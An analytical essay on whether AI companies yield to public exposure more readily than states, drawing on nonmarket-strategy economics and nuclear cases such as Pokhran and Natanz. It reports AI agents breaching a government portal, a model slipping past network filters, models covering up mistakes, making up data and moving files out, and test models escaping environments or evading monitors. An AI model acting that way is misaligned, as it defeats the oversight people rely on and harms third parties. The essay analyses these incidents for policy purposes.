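# Whether AI Companies Are More Sensitive to Public Exposure Than States

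## What public exposure is and what it can change

Public exposure occurs when outsiders reveal conduct or facilities that an organisation had not disclosed or had misdescribed. In 2021 independent researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found more than a hundred missile silos under construction near Yumen, in western China. The Chinese government had never announced them, and construction continued. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into a government health-statistics portal. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell the agency, and it paused training of its most capable models within days of the revelation.

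These two cases don't settle whether AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them), are more sensitive to public exposure than states. The pause had a more immediate cause. On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models got round network filters during training, the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Nobody outside the company can say how much the bad press contributed to the pause.

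Much exposure begins with open-source monitoring, the systematic study of legally available material such as commercial satellite images, permits and company documents. The practice has a longer history in arms control, where Igor Moric has argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that commercial imagery could soon make nuclear secrecy very difficult. For AI, monitoring starts with compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run models and the calculations they perform. A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a company produces a model, before anyone outside can use it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that this process is, at its core, training a predictor on a very large body of data. A satellite can photograph the building where a training run takes place, but not the run itself.

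When a company announces bad news about itself, that is disclosure rather than exposure. On 16 September 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI described six instances in which its models had, without permission, covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a company may well publish bad news because it expects a journalist to report it otherwise.

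### From publication to constraint

Publication by itself takes nothing away from anybody. For exposure to constrain an organisation, five things have to hold:

1. The conduct is visible to someone outside.
2. Outsiders attribute it to the right party.
3. An audience cares, the audience being those who learn of the exposure and can reward or punish the exposed party: customers, staff, investors, regulators, voters or other states.
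4. That audience has leverage, meaning that it can impose a loss if it chooses to act.
5. Changing course costs the exposed party less than bearing the loss.

These five links form a chain, so a strong link does not make up for a broken one. If, for illustration, each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time.

It can be hard to attribute AI development to a particular company. A photograph of a data centre does not show whose model is being trained inside, because a developer may rent its compute from another company. This is partly why *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) recommends that companies state who owns a cluster before a large run begins, so that governments know whom to hold responsible.

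When harm falls on third parties, meaning people who are not the company's customers, staff or investors, those with the most reason to care often have the least direct leverage over the company. An Australian agency whose files an AI agent has opened does not become a customer of OpenAI as a result, so it can't punish the company by cancelling a subscription. It has to go through a regulator, a court or the press.

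Leverage over a company also does not guarantee that an audience can change its conduct. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to allow its use for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court. In its prospectus for selling shares, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company acknowledges that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The dispute did not arise from an exposure, but the government had a great deal of leverage and still failed to move the company, which apparently thought giving way would be worse than losing federal business.

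### Five responses

What an exposed party then does falls under one or more of five headings:

- It stops: the exposed conduct ends.
- It delays: the conduct pauses, or happens later than planned, and the party means to resume.
- It hides better: the conduct continues, with more effort spent on escaping observation.
- It denies: the party disputes the facts, or disputes that they concern it.
- It carries on, and may not even answer.

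Unlike the other four, denial is a statement, and it can accompany any of them. A government that denies everything but quietly abandons the site has still changed its conduct. Correction here means such a change in conduct, not an apology, a denial or a new statement of policy. By this standard, OpenAI's promise on 16 September to investigate and report misalignment (behaviour of AI systems that runs against what people intended) was a statement of policy. Its pause in training was a delay, because the company said it would resume once it was confident of its safeguards.

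The pause also shows that outsiders need to be able to see both the conduct and its correction. If a government stops digging silos, the satellite that found them can confirm it, but outsiders are relying on a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI paused.

Deterrence is a separate effect, in which an actor holds back because it expects exposure. It leaves no event to classify, since the run was never started or the shortcut never taken. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect deterrence, citing auditing research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they anticipated an audit. But expecting exposure can just as well lead to concealment, which may look the same as restraint from outside. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November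 2026) reported a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and reserve them for internal use. Mills's sources said the motive was safety, but an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The change would also move the strongest systems out of public view.

### Who can press an AI developer

Four groups can put pressure on these companies through their reputation. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead them to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection. Investors can sell their shares or withhold new money, and Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing to informing them of threats to its business. Regulators can require reports. Companies must report incidents within 15 days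 under California's SB 53 and within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Employees can refuse work, resign or talk to reporters, and Mills says some of them fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

A government with a covert weapons programme faces few of these people, which is the intuitive reason to think companies are more sensitive to exposure. But the comparison is uneven because the two keep different things secret. Weapons programmes are usually secret by design. Even their existence may be secret, and revealing a site helps rival militaries whatever any audience thinks of it. An AI developer depends on publicity. It wants customers to know what its models can do and investors to know how much it is building, but it withholds particulars: which models it uses internally, what went wrong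 in testing, and what it plans to train next.

Exposing a state therefore tends to reveal that something exists, while exposing an AI developer tends to reveal a date, a number or an incident inside a business that everyone knew about. The company has sought public trust and can lose it, but outsiders often ask much less of it than they ask of a state. Telling an agency about a breach sooner is a much smaller change than dismantling an enrichment plant. If companies turn out to correct themselves more often than governments do, that may be partly because they were asked to change less.

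### What AI developers keep undisclosed

The largest hidden item is the internal model. Mills's sources told her that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, was already complaining about this gap in August 2025. It noted that the best-known models each spend months inside the company before release, and that OpenAI was holding back a model capable of gold-medal work in a leading mathematics competition. Safety testing explains part of the wait. The commentary's more troubling point was that a company whose system speeds up its own research would rather not sell that system to rivals.

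Kwon and Casper argue that a released system produces evidence whether or not its maker cooperates, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. An internal system produces none of this evidence, and information about it gets out only when the company chooses. Internal systems may also run with fewer safeguards, for instance in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and with permission to change code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper add that companies often make meaningful improvements when problems with released systems become visible, and that internal use removes this mechanism entirely. If they are right, public exposure works reasonably well for released products but fails for anything that happens before release, because the public never gets the evidence. Their claim that companies often improve still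 has to be checked against the record of companies that have been exposed.

A company can use a public model internally in ways that outsiders don't know about. Kwon and Casper count a model as internal only if the company reserves it for itself, whereas Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. To understand this use, outsiders would need to know how long the model works without a human steering it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool its monitors. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company might stay silent because competitors could learn its research strategy and working methods, or because admitting that models run with little oversight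 could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. A company that stays silent for the second reason believes that scrutiny would harm it, which suggests that public exposure has real leverage over the company, although the company has responded by concealing information.

The next gap in public knowledge concerns incidents. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to evade monitors. Many of these episodes were not yet public. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm in the world. Anthropic had itself published the finding that its Opus 5.5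 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where the task could not be solved any other way. Outsiders cannot sort the episodes, and in particular cannot separate failures provoked in a laboratory from events like the one in Australia.

Belfield listed what a company could share about its training plans before a large run: the start and end dates, the compute it expects to use, a description of the data, the capability it expects and the risk thresholds that capability might approach, and the location and ownership of the computing cluster. Companies know all of this in advance, but each item has commercial value. Others could use the dates to infer release plans and the compute to estimate costs, and a description of the data might, as critics allege, supply evidence for copyright suits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be publicly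 transparent about how they assess risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company could use that exception to withhold most of the items on Belfield's list if it wanted to. Belfield wanted the advantages and disadvantages of sharing weighed for each item, with the more sensitive details going to home governments.

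AI companies voluntarily disclose little about their compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 companies, of which nine named their compute provider but only IBM and Writer reported how much compute their final training run had used. Judging by outside estimates, the developers that disclosed the least about compute made the models that probably used the most.

Confidential reporting fills some of these gaps, but only for regulators. California and New York both require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law provides an independent way to verify them and that key terms such as "extensively" are undefined. The federal bill they examined would let officials request code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it has no enforcement against a system that never leaves the company. A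 regulator with a confidential summary may have more leverage than the public, but it still relies on the company's own account.

Companies sometimes disclose closely guarded information unprompted. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each next piece of text. A lower score means better prediction. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets and reports scores on a fixed sample of company code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of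 Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that this was more than Anthropic had shared. So a developer can decide to accept the commercial harm of disclosure. Outsiders still cannot tell from the figures when OpenAI will next train a model or with how much compute, and without comparable figures from other developers, they have little to check them against.

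## Why a company might yield where a government would not, and the reverse

An organisation whose conduct has been exposed can change course, continue openly or hide what it does. If it changes course, it loses the value of the conduct, V. If it continues openly, it faces a possible loss L from each audience, weighted by the probability p that the audience acts. If it hides, it takes on a burden H, which includes the effort of concealment and the risk of a second exposure.

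The organisation changes course when the sum of p × L over all its audiences exceeds V, and it hides when H is smaller than both that sum and V. Denial is an attempt to lower p. The sum includes only losses that the organisation can avoid by changing. If customers will leave whatever it does, losing them gives it no reason to change.

Suppose a journalist reveals that a company skipped a safety test it had promised. In this invented example, running the test now would delay a release by six weeks and cost $300 million. The company estimates that not running it carries a 20% chance of losing $600 million because customers leave, a 15% chance of losing $1 billion through investors, a 25% chance of losing $400 million through regulators, and a 10% chance of losing $500 million through staff. The expected loss is $420 million, and concealing the work would cost $450 million. Both are more than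 the cost of running the test, so the company accepts the delay.

If a rival were six weeks behind, the delay would lose the company its lead and another $400 million in contracts, so V would rise to $700 million. The company would then carry on, even though the audiences are as angry and as powerful as before.

A government with a secret weapons programme may believe that it will fall without the weapon. Suppose it values the programme at $100 billion and expects exposure to cost it $14 billion on average: a 60% chance of losing $20 billion to sanctions from hostile states, a 30% chance of losing $5 billion through reduced support from allies, and a 5% chance of losing $10 billion to unrest at home. Moving the work underground costs $5 billion, so the government does that rather than end the programme.

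| Invented case | Value of continuing (V) | Expected loss from audiences | Cost of hiding (H) | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, no close rival | $300m | $420m | $450m | Delay |
| Company, rival six weeks behind | $700m | $420m | $450m | Carry on |
| Government that fears for its survival | $100bn | $14bn | $5bn | Hide |

The government expects to lose more than thirty times as much as the company, but it still does not stop, because continuing is worth more to it than the loss. This would be true even if all three of its audiences were certain to act, since it would then lose only $35 billion. The company's decision depends on the same comparison, and changing only the value of continuing is enough to reverse it.

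The model is crude. A government that fears for its survival may refuse to give up a weapon whatever it is offered, while one that wants the weapon mainly for prestige may give it up for little in return. The chances also depend on one another, because a regulator's investigation can frighten customers and investors who would otherwise have done nothing.

### Customers, staff and capital

The economist David Baron calls this kind of pressure private politics, which he defines in *Private Politics* (2003) as conflict and its resolution without reliance on law or government. An activist group that wants a company to change goes to the company, and it has bargaining power because, as Baron argued in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), the public might take the group's side.

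Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned the bargain into a formal model. The activist makes a demand, promises a reward r if the company meets it and threatens a harm h if the company refuses. With π(x₀) as the profit from present practice and π(x_D) as the profit after conceding, the company gives in when

h + r ≥ π(x₀) − π(x_D).

This adds a reward to the rule above. Besides a boycott, the harm can be trouble with hiring, a higher cost of capital or attention from politicians. In the model, some companies refuse on principle whatever the sum, and the activist does not know beforehand whether it faces one of them.

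The best-known success involved Shell. In April 1995 Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell planned to sink in the North Sea. Baron (2003) recounts in *Going Head to Head* that Shell's petrol sales in Germany fell by 20 to 30% that June, worker representatives on the supervisory board of Shell Germany protested, and the German economics minister joined the boycott. Shell gave in that month. Motorists could join the boycott without knowing anything about deep-sea disposal, and they could usually buy petrol from another station nearby.

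A company without a public brand is harder to hurt directly, but activists can put pressure on its customers instead. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network, which wanted to end logging in old-growth forests, pressed the copy-shop chain Kinko's and then the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's. Once those buyers had agreed to stop selling the wood, the timber company Boise Cascade stopped logging it. AI developers can be pressured both directly and through their customers, since they sell to the public and to other businesses.

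Albert Hirschman had described the underlying mechanism decades earlier in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). In his account, management learns of its failings either because customers and members leave, which he called exit, or because they complain to management, to a higher authority or to anyone who will listen, which he called voice. Hirschman later recalled that he had treated exit as generally involving no sacrifice except where loyalty held people back, and voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money.

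Customers can put pressure on an AI developer more easily than citizens can on a state. A subscriber can cancel in a minute, whereas a citizen who emigrates has to give up a home, and one who complains in a dictatorship may go to prison. Employees have more influence than their share of the people involved would imply, because they can object to things that customers never see, such as an unreleased model, and can credibly threaten to leave for a competitor.

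The threat of exit can restrain states too. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) noted that Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed the movable wealth of the eighteenth century as a restraint on arbitrary rule, because its owners could take it elsewhere. But that restraint depends on people with money to move, who may not object to a secret missile programme.

Losing customers does not always force a business to improve, either. Hirschman came to his theory through the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though trucks were taking their freight. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the customers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks, and the managers cared little because the government owned and subsidised the line. An AI developer with patient investors is in a somewhat similar position, because departing customers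 hurt it less while new capital covers its losses. The investors then become the audience that matters, and a developer that has to raise money again next year can't ignore them for long.

Companies also answer to courts and regulators. A judge can order a company to hand over documents and fine it if it refuses. Nobody has that power over a sovereign government, and foreign states that want to punish one must agree among themselves and accept some losses themselves. But a company, unlike a government, can move its activity to where the rules are looser. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* by Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) lists this tactic, called regulatory arbitrage, among the ways firms respond to activists.

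Michael Brune, who ran the Rainforest Action Network, told interviewers that companies "were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were." His comparison did not cover the people who run covert weapons programmes, and he had chosen which companies to target. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists prefer targets that look likely to yield, so the observed campaigns make companies look more responsive than they generally are. The Rainforest Action Network picked Ford over General Motors partly because Ford's chairman seemed sympathetic.

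Baron adds that most boycotts probably fail and that people remember the ones that worked. He describes stock-market studies of boycotted companies as largely inconclusive. But he also notes that lists of campaigns understate their influence, because they leave out companies that change before a campaign starts. Counting vetoes understates the president's power in the same way, because Congress rewrites bills to avoid them.

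Baron's theory of private politics predicts that AI developers will concede when their brand is strong, the demand costs little to meet and customers can easily switch to a competitor. The theory is much less useful for predicting how states respond, because Baron designed it for conflicts that bypass government.

### Where the pressure fails

A company might hold out because its customers have little reason to leave in protest. Each customer who leaves makes almost no difference, and everyone who cares about the issue benefits if the company gives in, whether or not they took part. Baron and Diermeier therefore treat a campaign as a public good with a free-rider problem. They also report that campaigns against animal testing succeeded against cosmetics firms and failed against drug companies. A business that has built its software around one AI model would probably find it harder to switch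 than a lipstick buyer would, but easier than a patient would.

Third-party harm weakens the link further. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt other people. Markets help to discipline companies for the first kind, because buyers avoid dangerous products, but they do too little to prevent catastrophes that hurt third parties. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a reason to find gaps that insurance could fill, but this argument about markets doesn't depend on his conclusion about insurance.

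He also describes "judgment-proofness", which occurs when a firm's assets would not cover the harm it might cause. In the decision model, this caps L. A company worth $50 billion that risks $500 billion of damage to strangers can lose only $50 billion, so it would be too willing to continue even if courts never missed a case.

Brent Spar shows that customers sometimes punish a company for harm that doesn't directly affect them, as German motorists did when they boycotted Shell. But Greenpeace had television pictures and a comparison with household rubbish that anyone could follow. A complaint that too few human experts reviewed changes to a training process would be much harder to campaign on, even if it matters more.

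Competition between developers is the more serious difficulty. V. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that developers may have a commercial motive to build safe systems, but argues that fierce competition distorts the balance of cost and benefit. A company that pauses alone bears the expense and loses customers to a rival. The public may be no safer if that rival releases an equally risky system.

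In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the change that an activist can profitably demand falls with the square of the company's marginal cost of changing. If competition among AI companies doubled that cost, the activist would demand a quarter as much. Frequent concessions by competing companies could therefore mean just that their critics have learned to ask for little.

The same theory suggests a solution, since a company that has conceded wants its competitors to concede too. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to do the same. If every AI developer expects to be targeted in turn, the first to yield loses less. But AI developers can't urge their competitors to follow so freely. Felstead reports that they fear antitrust law, which forbids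 some agreements between competitors, and an agreement to pause development restricts output on its face. When activists single out one company, its customers can easily switch to a competitor, but the company also loses more by giving in.

A government may protect the company. If officials believe that a developer's models are vital to national power, the chance that a regulator acts may fall close to zero, and investors who expect a rescue have less to lose. Trout calls this second effect "charity hazard" and asks whether the AI industry is already too big to fail. Such protection makes a private company behave more like a state programme, but it is not guaranteed. The federal government, for example, went from being Anthropic's customer to being its adversary.

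Expecting a campaign can also lead a company to improve its conduct beforehand, but only if it believes activists will then leave it alone. If they respond with a larger demand, the company gains nothing by improving early. Baron and Diermeier think a single group can earn a reputation for keeping its side of the bargain, but that reputation doesn't bind other groups. Loosely organised critics of AI can threaten a developer more easily than they can promise to leave it alone, so the threat may not lead it to improve early.

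A company that advertises its virtue exposes itself to criticism. BP presented itself as the responsible oil company, and Greenpeace used that image to push it over drilling in the Arctic. When Jesse Jackson threatened Anheuser-Busch with a boycott in 1982 over its treatment of black Americans, the company had a record it could defend. It published that record, refused high-level meetings for months and outlasted him. An AI developer that sells itself as the safe choice will be easier to embarrass, unless its conduct stands up to inspection.

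### What silence gives away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to think exposure might hardly be necessary. Suppose every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and can prove its score at no cost. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so companies above 50 gain by publishing. Buyers then infer that the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

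It depends on conditions that are easy to break:

- Outsiders must be able to verify what a company publishes. If lying is free, a published score means nothing.
- Publishing must cost nothing. If it costs the equivalent of 20 points, companies scoring below 40 do better by saying nothing.
- Outsiders must know that the company has the information. If half the companies had never run the test, those scoring below about 41 could stay silent and pass for untested.
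- The audience must notice the silence and think the worse of it.
- Everyone in the audience must agree on what counts as good news.

The theory of unravelling holds that companies disclose even poor results because outsiders would otherwise assume the worst. This requires that disclosure do the company little harm and that outsiders know it has something to disclose. AI developers don't fit these conditions well. Publishing compute figures or training dates would hurt them commercially, and outsiders often don't know which tests a company ran on an internal model, so they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has no result to report. The theory therefore predicts much more candour about released products, where buyers compare scores and researchers can repeat the tests, than about what happens before release.

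Outside exposure can restore one of the missing conditions. If someone leaks that a certain test took place, even without its result, the audience learns that the company has something to disclose, and "no comment" becomes more damaging.

The result predicts very little for states, because their audiences want opposite things. Proof that a country has few missiles reassures its neighbours but may also tempt them to attack. So a government with an excellent record of compliance may still prefer that nobody check it.

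### When secrecy protects something

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models that preference with one state that might arm and another that watches it. A deal to limit arms must let the watching state catch cheating without learning things that would help it attack. More openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it also exposes bases, weaknesses and people. If the watching state needs more openness than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both would be better off with one.

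Coe and Vaynman prove that without that trade-off, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is therefore what inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the weapons programmes the inspectors were looking for, but its concealment made it look as if it was still running them.

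The model covers inspections that a state agrees to, which differ from exposure by strangers. But it also allows for what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal works only if these sources can detect cheating well enough, given how tempting it is to cheat. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Open-source monitoring resembles a closed deal, except that the public does the watching instead of spies.

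The theory predicts that states will resist exposure wherever it would help an enemy, whether or not they have broken a promise. Its predictions for AI developers are mixed. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mild where civilian firms with no security role own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. Most American data centres fit that description reasonably well. They also expect the trade-off to worsen when the restricted activity is small, quick and hard to tell from ordinary civilian work, and they name cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. By that reasoning, a data centre should be easier to limit than the model trained in it.

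The civilian description also will not always hold. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the dilemma that states want to curb military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. As governments adopt AI models for military work, more of what a developer hides becomes a security secret as well as a commercial one. The developer's reasons for refusing outside scrutiny then start to resemble Iraq's or Britain's, and it gains a government willing to repeat them.

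### The argument over training in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would conceal it for months while using it to build stronger systems. By AGI he meant a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies already usually waited three to nine months to announce a leading capability after creating it.

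In his account, the leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder, and a forced shutdown. They would tell the White House about the project, because a president who had not been told might close it, but one who already knew would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly for fear of losing funding. In the decision model, the leaders hide the project because they think exposure would threaten it, and they tell the White House because only it could protect them from the other audiences.

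Kokotajlo objected that a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, under pressure and with strong motives to believe that it was. He added that even if they judged correctly, they could use the system to take power. He wanted companies to publish their internal capabilities and safety arguments, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to internal models. He expected this to put ten to a thousand times more brainpower on the safety problem.

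He had once thought the opposite, that openness would feed a race. He changed his mind because he thought that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Readers of the post disputed this point. One argued that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so they would still learn a lot from disclosure, including which research directions work and what to show investors when asking for more money. That reader also worried that most disclosures would come from careful companies and that reckless ones would learn the most from them, and estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would, on balance, reduce spending on safety. Another reader doubted that openness would spread power, because a government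 that learned of such a system would probably seize control of it.

A defender of the proposal replied that these were good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that the question was what would happen if a rule bound every company. The defender questioned whether a leading company would use a larger lead over its rivals to work on safety. If it would not, keeping rivals ignorant would achieve little. The defender also thought that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was going on, while everyone else could dismiss it as hype because they had no credible source. On that view, exposure would mainly engage people who had not yet taken the matter seriously.

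The critic conceded that closely monitoring outside researchers could limit misuse, but the two did not settle how much disclosure would speed up competitors. That question matters for leaks as well as for voluntary disclosure. If a leaked training method lets a rival catch up in weeks, the exposed company has more reason to continue just as the leak rouses its critics. A leak that reveals only a failed safety test or a concealed incident gives rivals much less to copy, so critics who want a company to slow down have good reason to prefer it.

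## What governments did when hidden weapons programmes were revealed

In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, fourteen months after an exile group revealed its unfinished plant at Natanz. In 1986 a former technician gave a British newspaper his photographs of weapons work at Israel's Dimona reactor, but Israel made no visible changes there. The evidence about Dimona was better because it came from inside the building. But Iran faced inspectors and the threat of sanctions, while Israel's main ally did not want to press it.

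The table lists these cases alongside India's and China's. People working from open sources made the discovery in only one of the six episodes.

| Episode | Who exposed it | Audience with leverage | Response | How long the change lasted | Concealment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's test preparations, 1995 | US spy satellites, then a press leak | The US and other major powers | Delay, if India had meant to test | Nearly two and a half years | Much better |
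| India's test preparations, 1998 | Nobody, until the explosions | None in time | Hid better, then tested | No change | India announced the tests itself |
| Iran's Natanz plant, 2002 | An exile group | UN inspectors, European governments, the US | Delay | A little over two years | Better, at Fordow |
| Iran's Fordow plant, 2009 | Iran, then the US, British and French governments | The same, with sanctions in force | Carried on, then paused under a later deal | Nearly four years, from 2016 | Inspectors gained access |
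| Israel's Dimona reactor, 1986 | A former technician | The US, which did not use it | Carried on | No change | Israel jailed the technician |
| China's silo fields, 2021 | Independent analysts with commercial images | None | Carried on | No change | No clear improvement |

### India learns what the satellites look for

In late 1995 American spy satellites photographed new activity at Pokhran, the desert site where India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. According to Burr (2013), who edited the declassified American papers on the episode for the National Security Archive, the State Department told its embassy on 10 December to express "grave concerns". Within days Ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire on India. President Clinton telephoned Rao, who replied that India would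 act responsibly.

The State Department wanted to keep this private, but the New York Times published the story on 15 December. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles on the subcontinent* (1999), the American press reports rested on leaked US intelligence. Open-source analysts Gupta and Pabian later checked the allegations in *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert* (1997), using commercial satellite images, news reports and scientific articles. They did this partly to find out whether such images could help police a ban on nuclear tests.

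India did not test that winter. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a report for the US Congress, says many observers credited American protests. But Rao may never have decided to test. US officials preparing to brief Congress on 15 December didn't believe he had. In January the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it typical of him to let the scientists prepare while withholding permission, and Burr accepts that reading. ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary* also asks whether there is evidence of a firm decision to test. It suggests that Rao, with an election less than six months away, expected severe sanctions.

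If that is right, the sanctions restrained Rao, and he could have foreseen them without seeing a photograph. Wisner's visit may have made them seem more certain. The Americans doubted that they had enough leverage. Robert Rochlin, a senior scientist at the US arms-control agency, wrote in a draft paper on 11 December that Washington could not reverse an Indian decision alone and would need all the major states to intervene together. American analysts were also unsure what the photographs showed. They puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, and one message called the evidence "clear as mud".

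A Hindu nationalist government that had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons took office in March 1998. It carried out tests on 11 and 13 May, and American intelligence gave no warning. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that Wisner's protest had taught India which signs the analysts looked for. The Indians now worked at night and returned heavy equipment to where it had been parked by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage nets and the cables under sand and native plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false identities and wore army fatigues at the site so that they would look like maintenance troops in pictures.

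India also set up a decoy at a missile range more than a thousand miles away. It was preparing a minor anti-aircraft missile test there and moved in extra equipment to make the work look like preparation for a ballistic missile test, which it knew American analysts cared about. US satellites reportedly concentrated on that range and took few or no pictures of Pokhran.

The deception only partly explains the surprise. Best notes that the Americans were checking Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and according to Burr, satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had analysed them in time. Still, the 1995 protest at most delayed India's testing, and it helped India hide the next attempt. Open-source analysts who publish annotated photographs give every government the same lesson in concealment that Wisner gave India in private.

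### Iran suspends, resumes and digs deeper

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or, if run for longer, material for a bomb. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named Natanz as a nuclear site at a press conference in Washington. The source of its information is still disputed, and many suspect a foreign intelligence service. In December a private research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable enrichment plant. Open-source monitoring helped to confirm and explain the exposure but did not provide the original tip.

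Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited Natanz in February 2003. They could learn more than photographs showed by taking samples and asking questions that Iran was obliged by treaty to answer. In September the agency's board gave Iran until the end of October to account for its nuclear work. On 21 October, with the British, French and German foreign ministers in Tehran, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections.

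The best evidence that exposure made a difference is the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. They concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its secret weapons work in the autumn of 2003, and that it had done so mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared activities. The Indian papers do not support so strong a claim. However, the United States had invaded Iraq that March, which put an American army on Iran's border, so it is hard to tell how much Iran was influenced by fear of inspectors rather than of invasion. The halt may have been incomplete, since the IAEA concluded in 2015 that some weapons-related work had continued after 2003.

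Iran suspended enrichment for a little over two years. It resumed an earlier stage of uranium processing in August 2005 and enrichment itself in early 2006, after talks with the Europeans failed to produce an offer it would accept. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December, but Iran kept installing centrifuges.

In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was returning to an older reporting rule, under which it had to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could make this change alone. By then, according to Western governments, Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Their intelligence services had been following the work for some time when Iran wrote to the IAEA about the site on 21 September 2009, and Iran had probably learned that they knew. Four days later the American,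 British and French leaders announced the site publicly.

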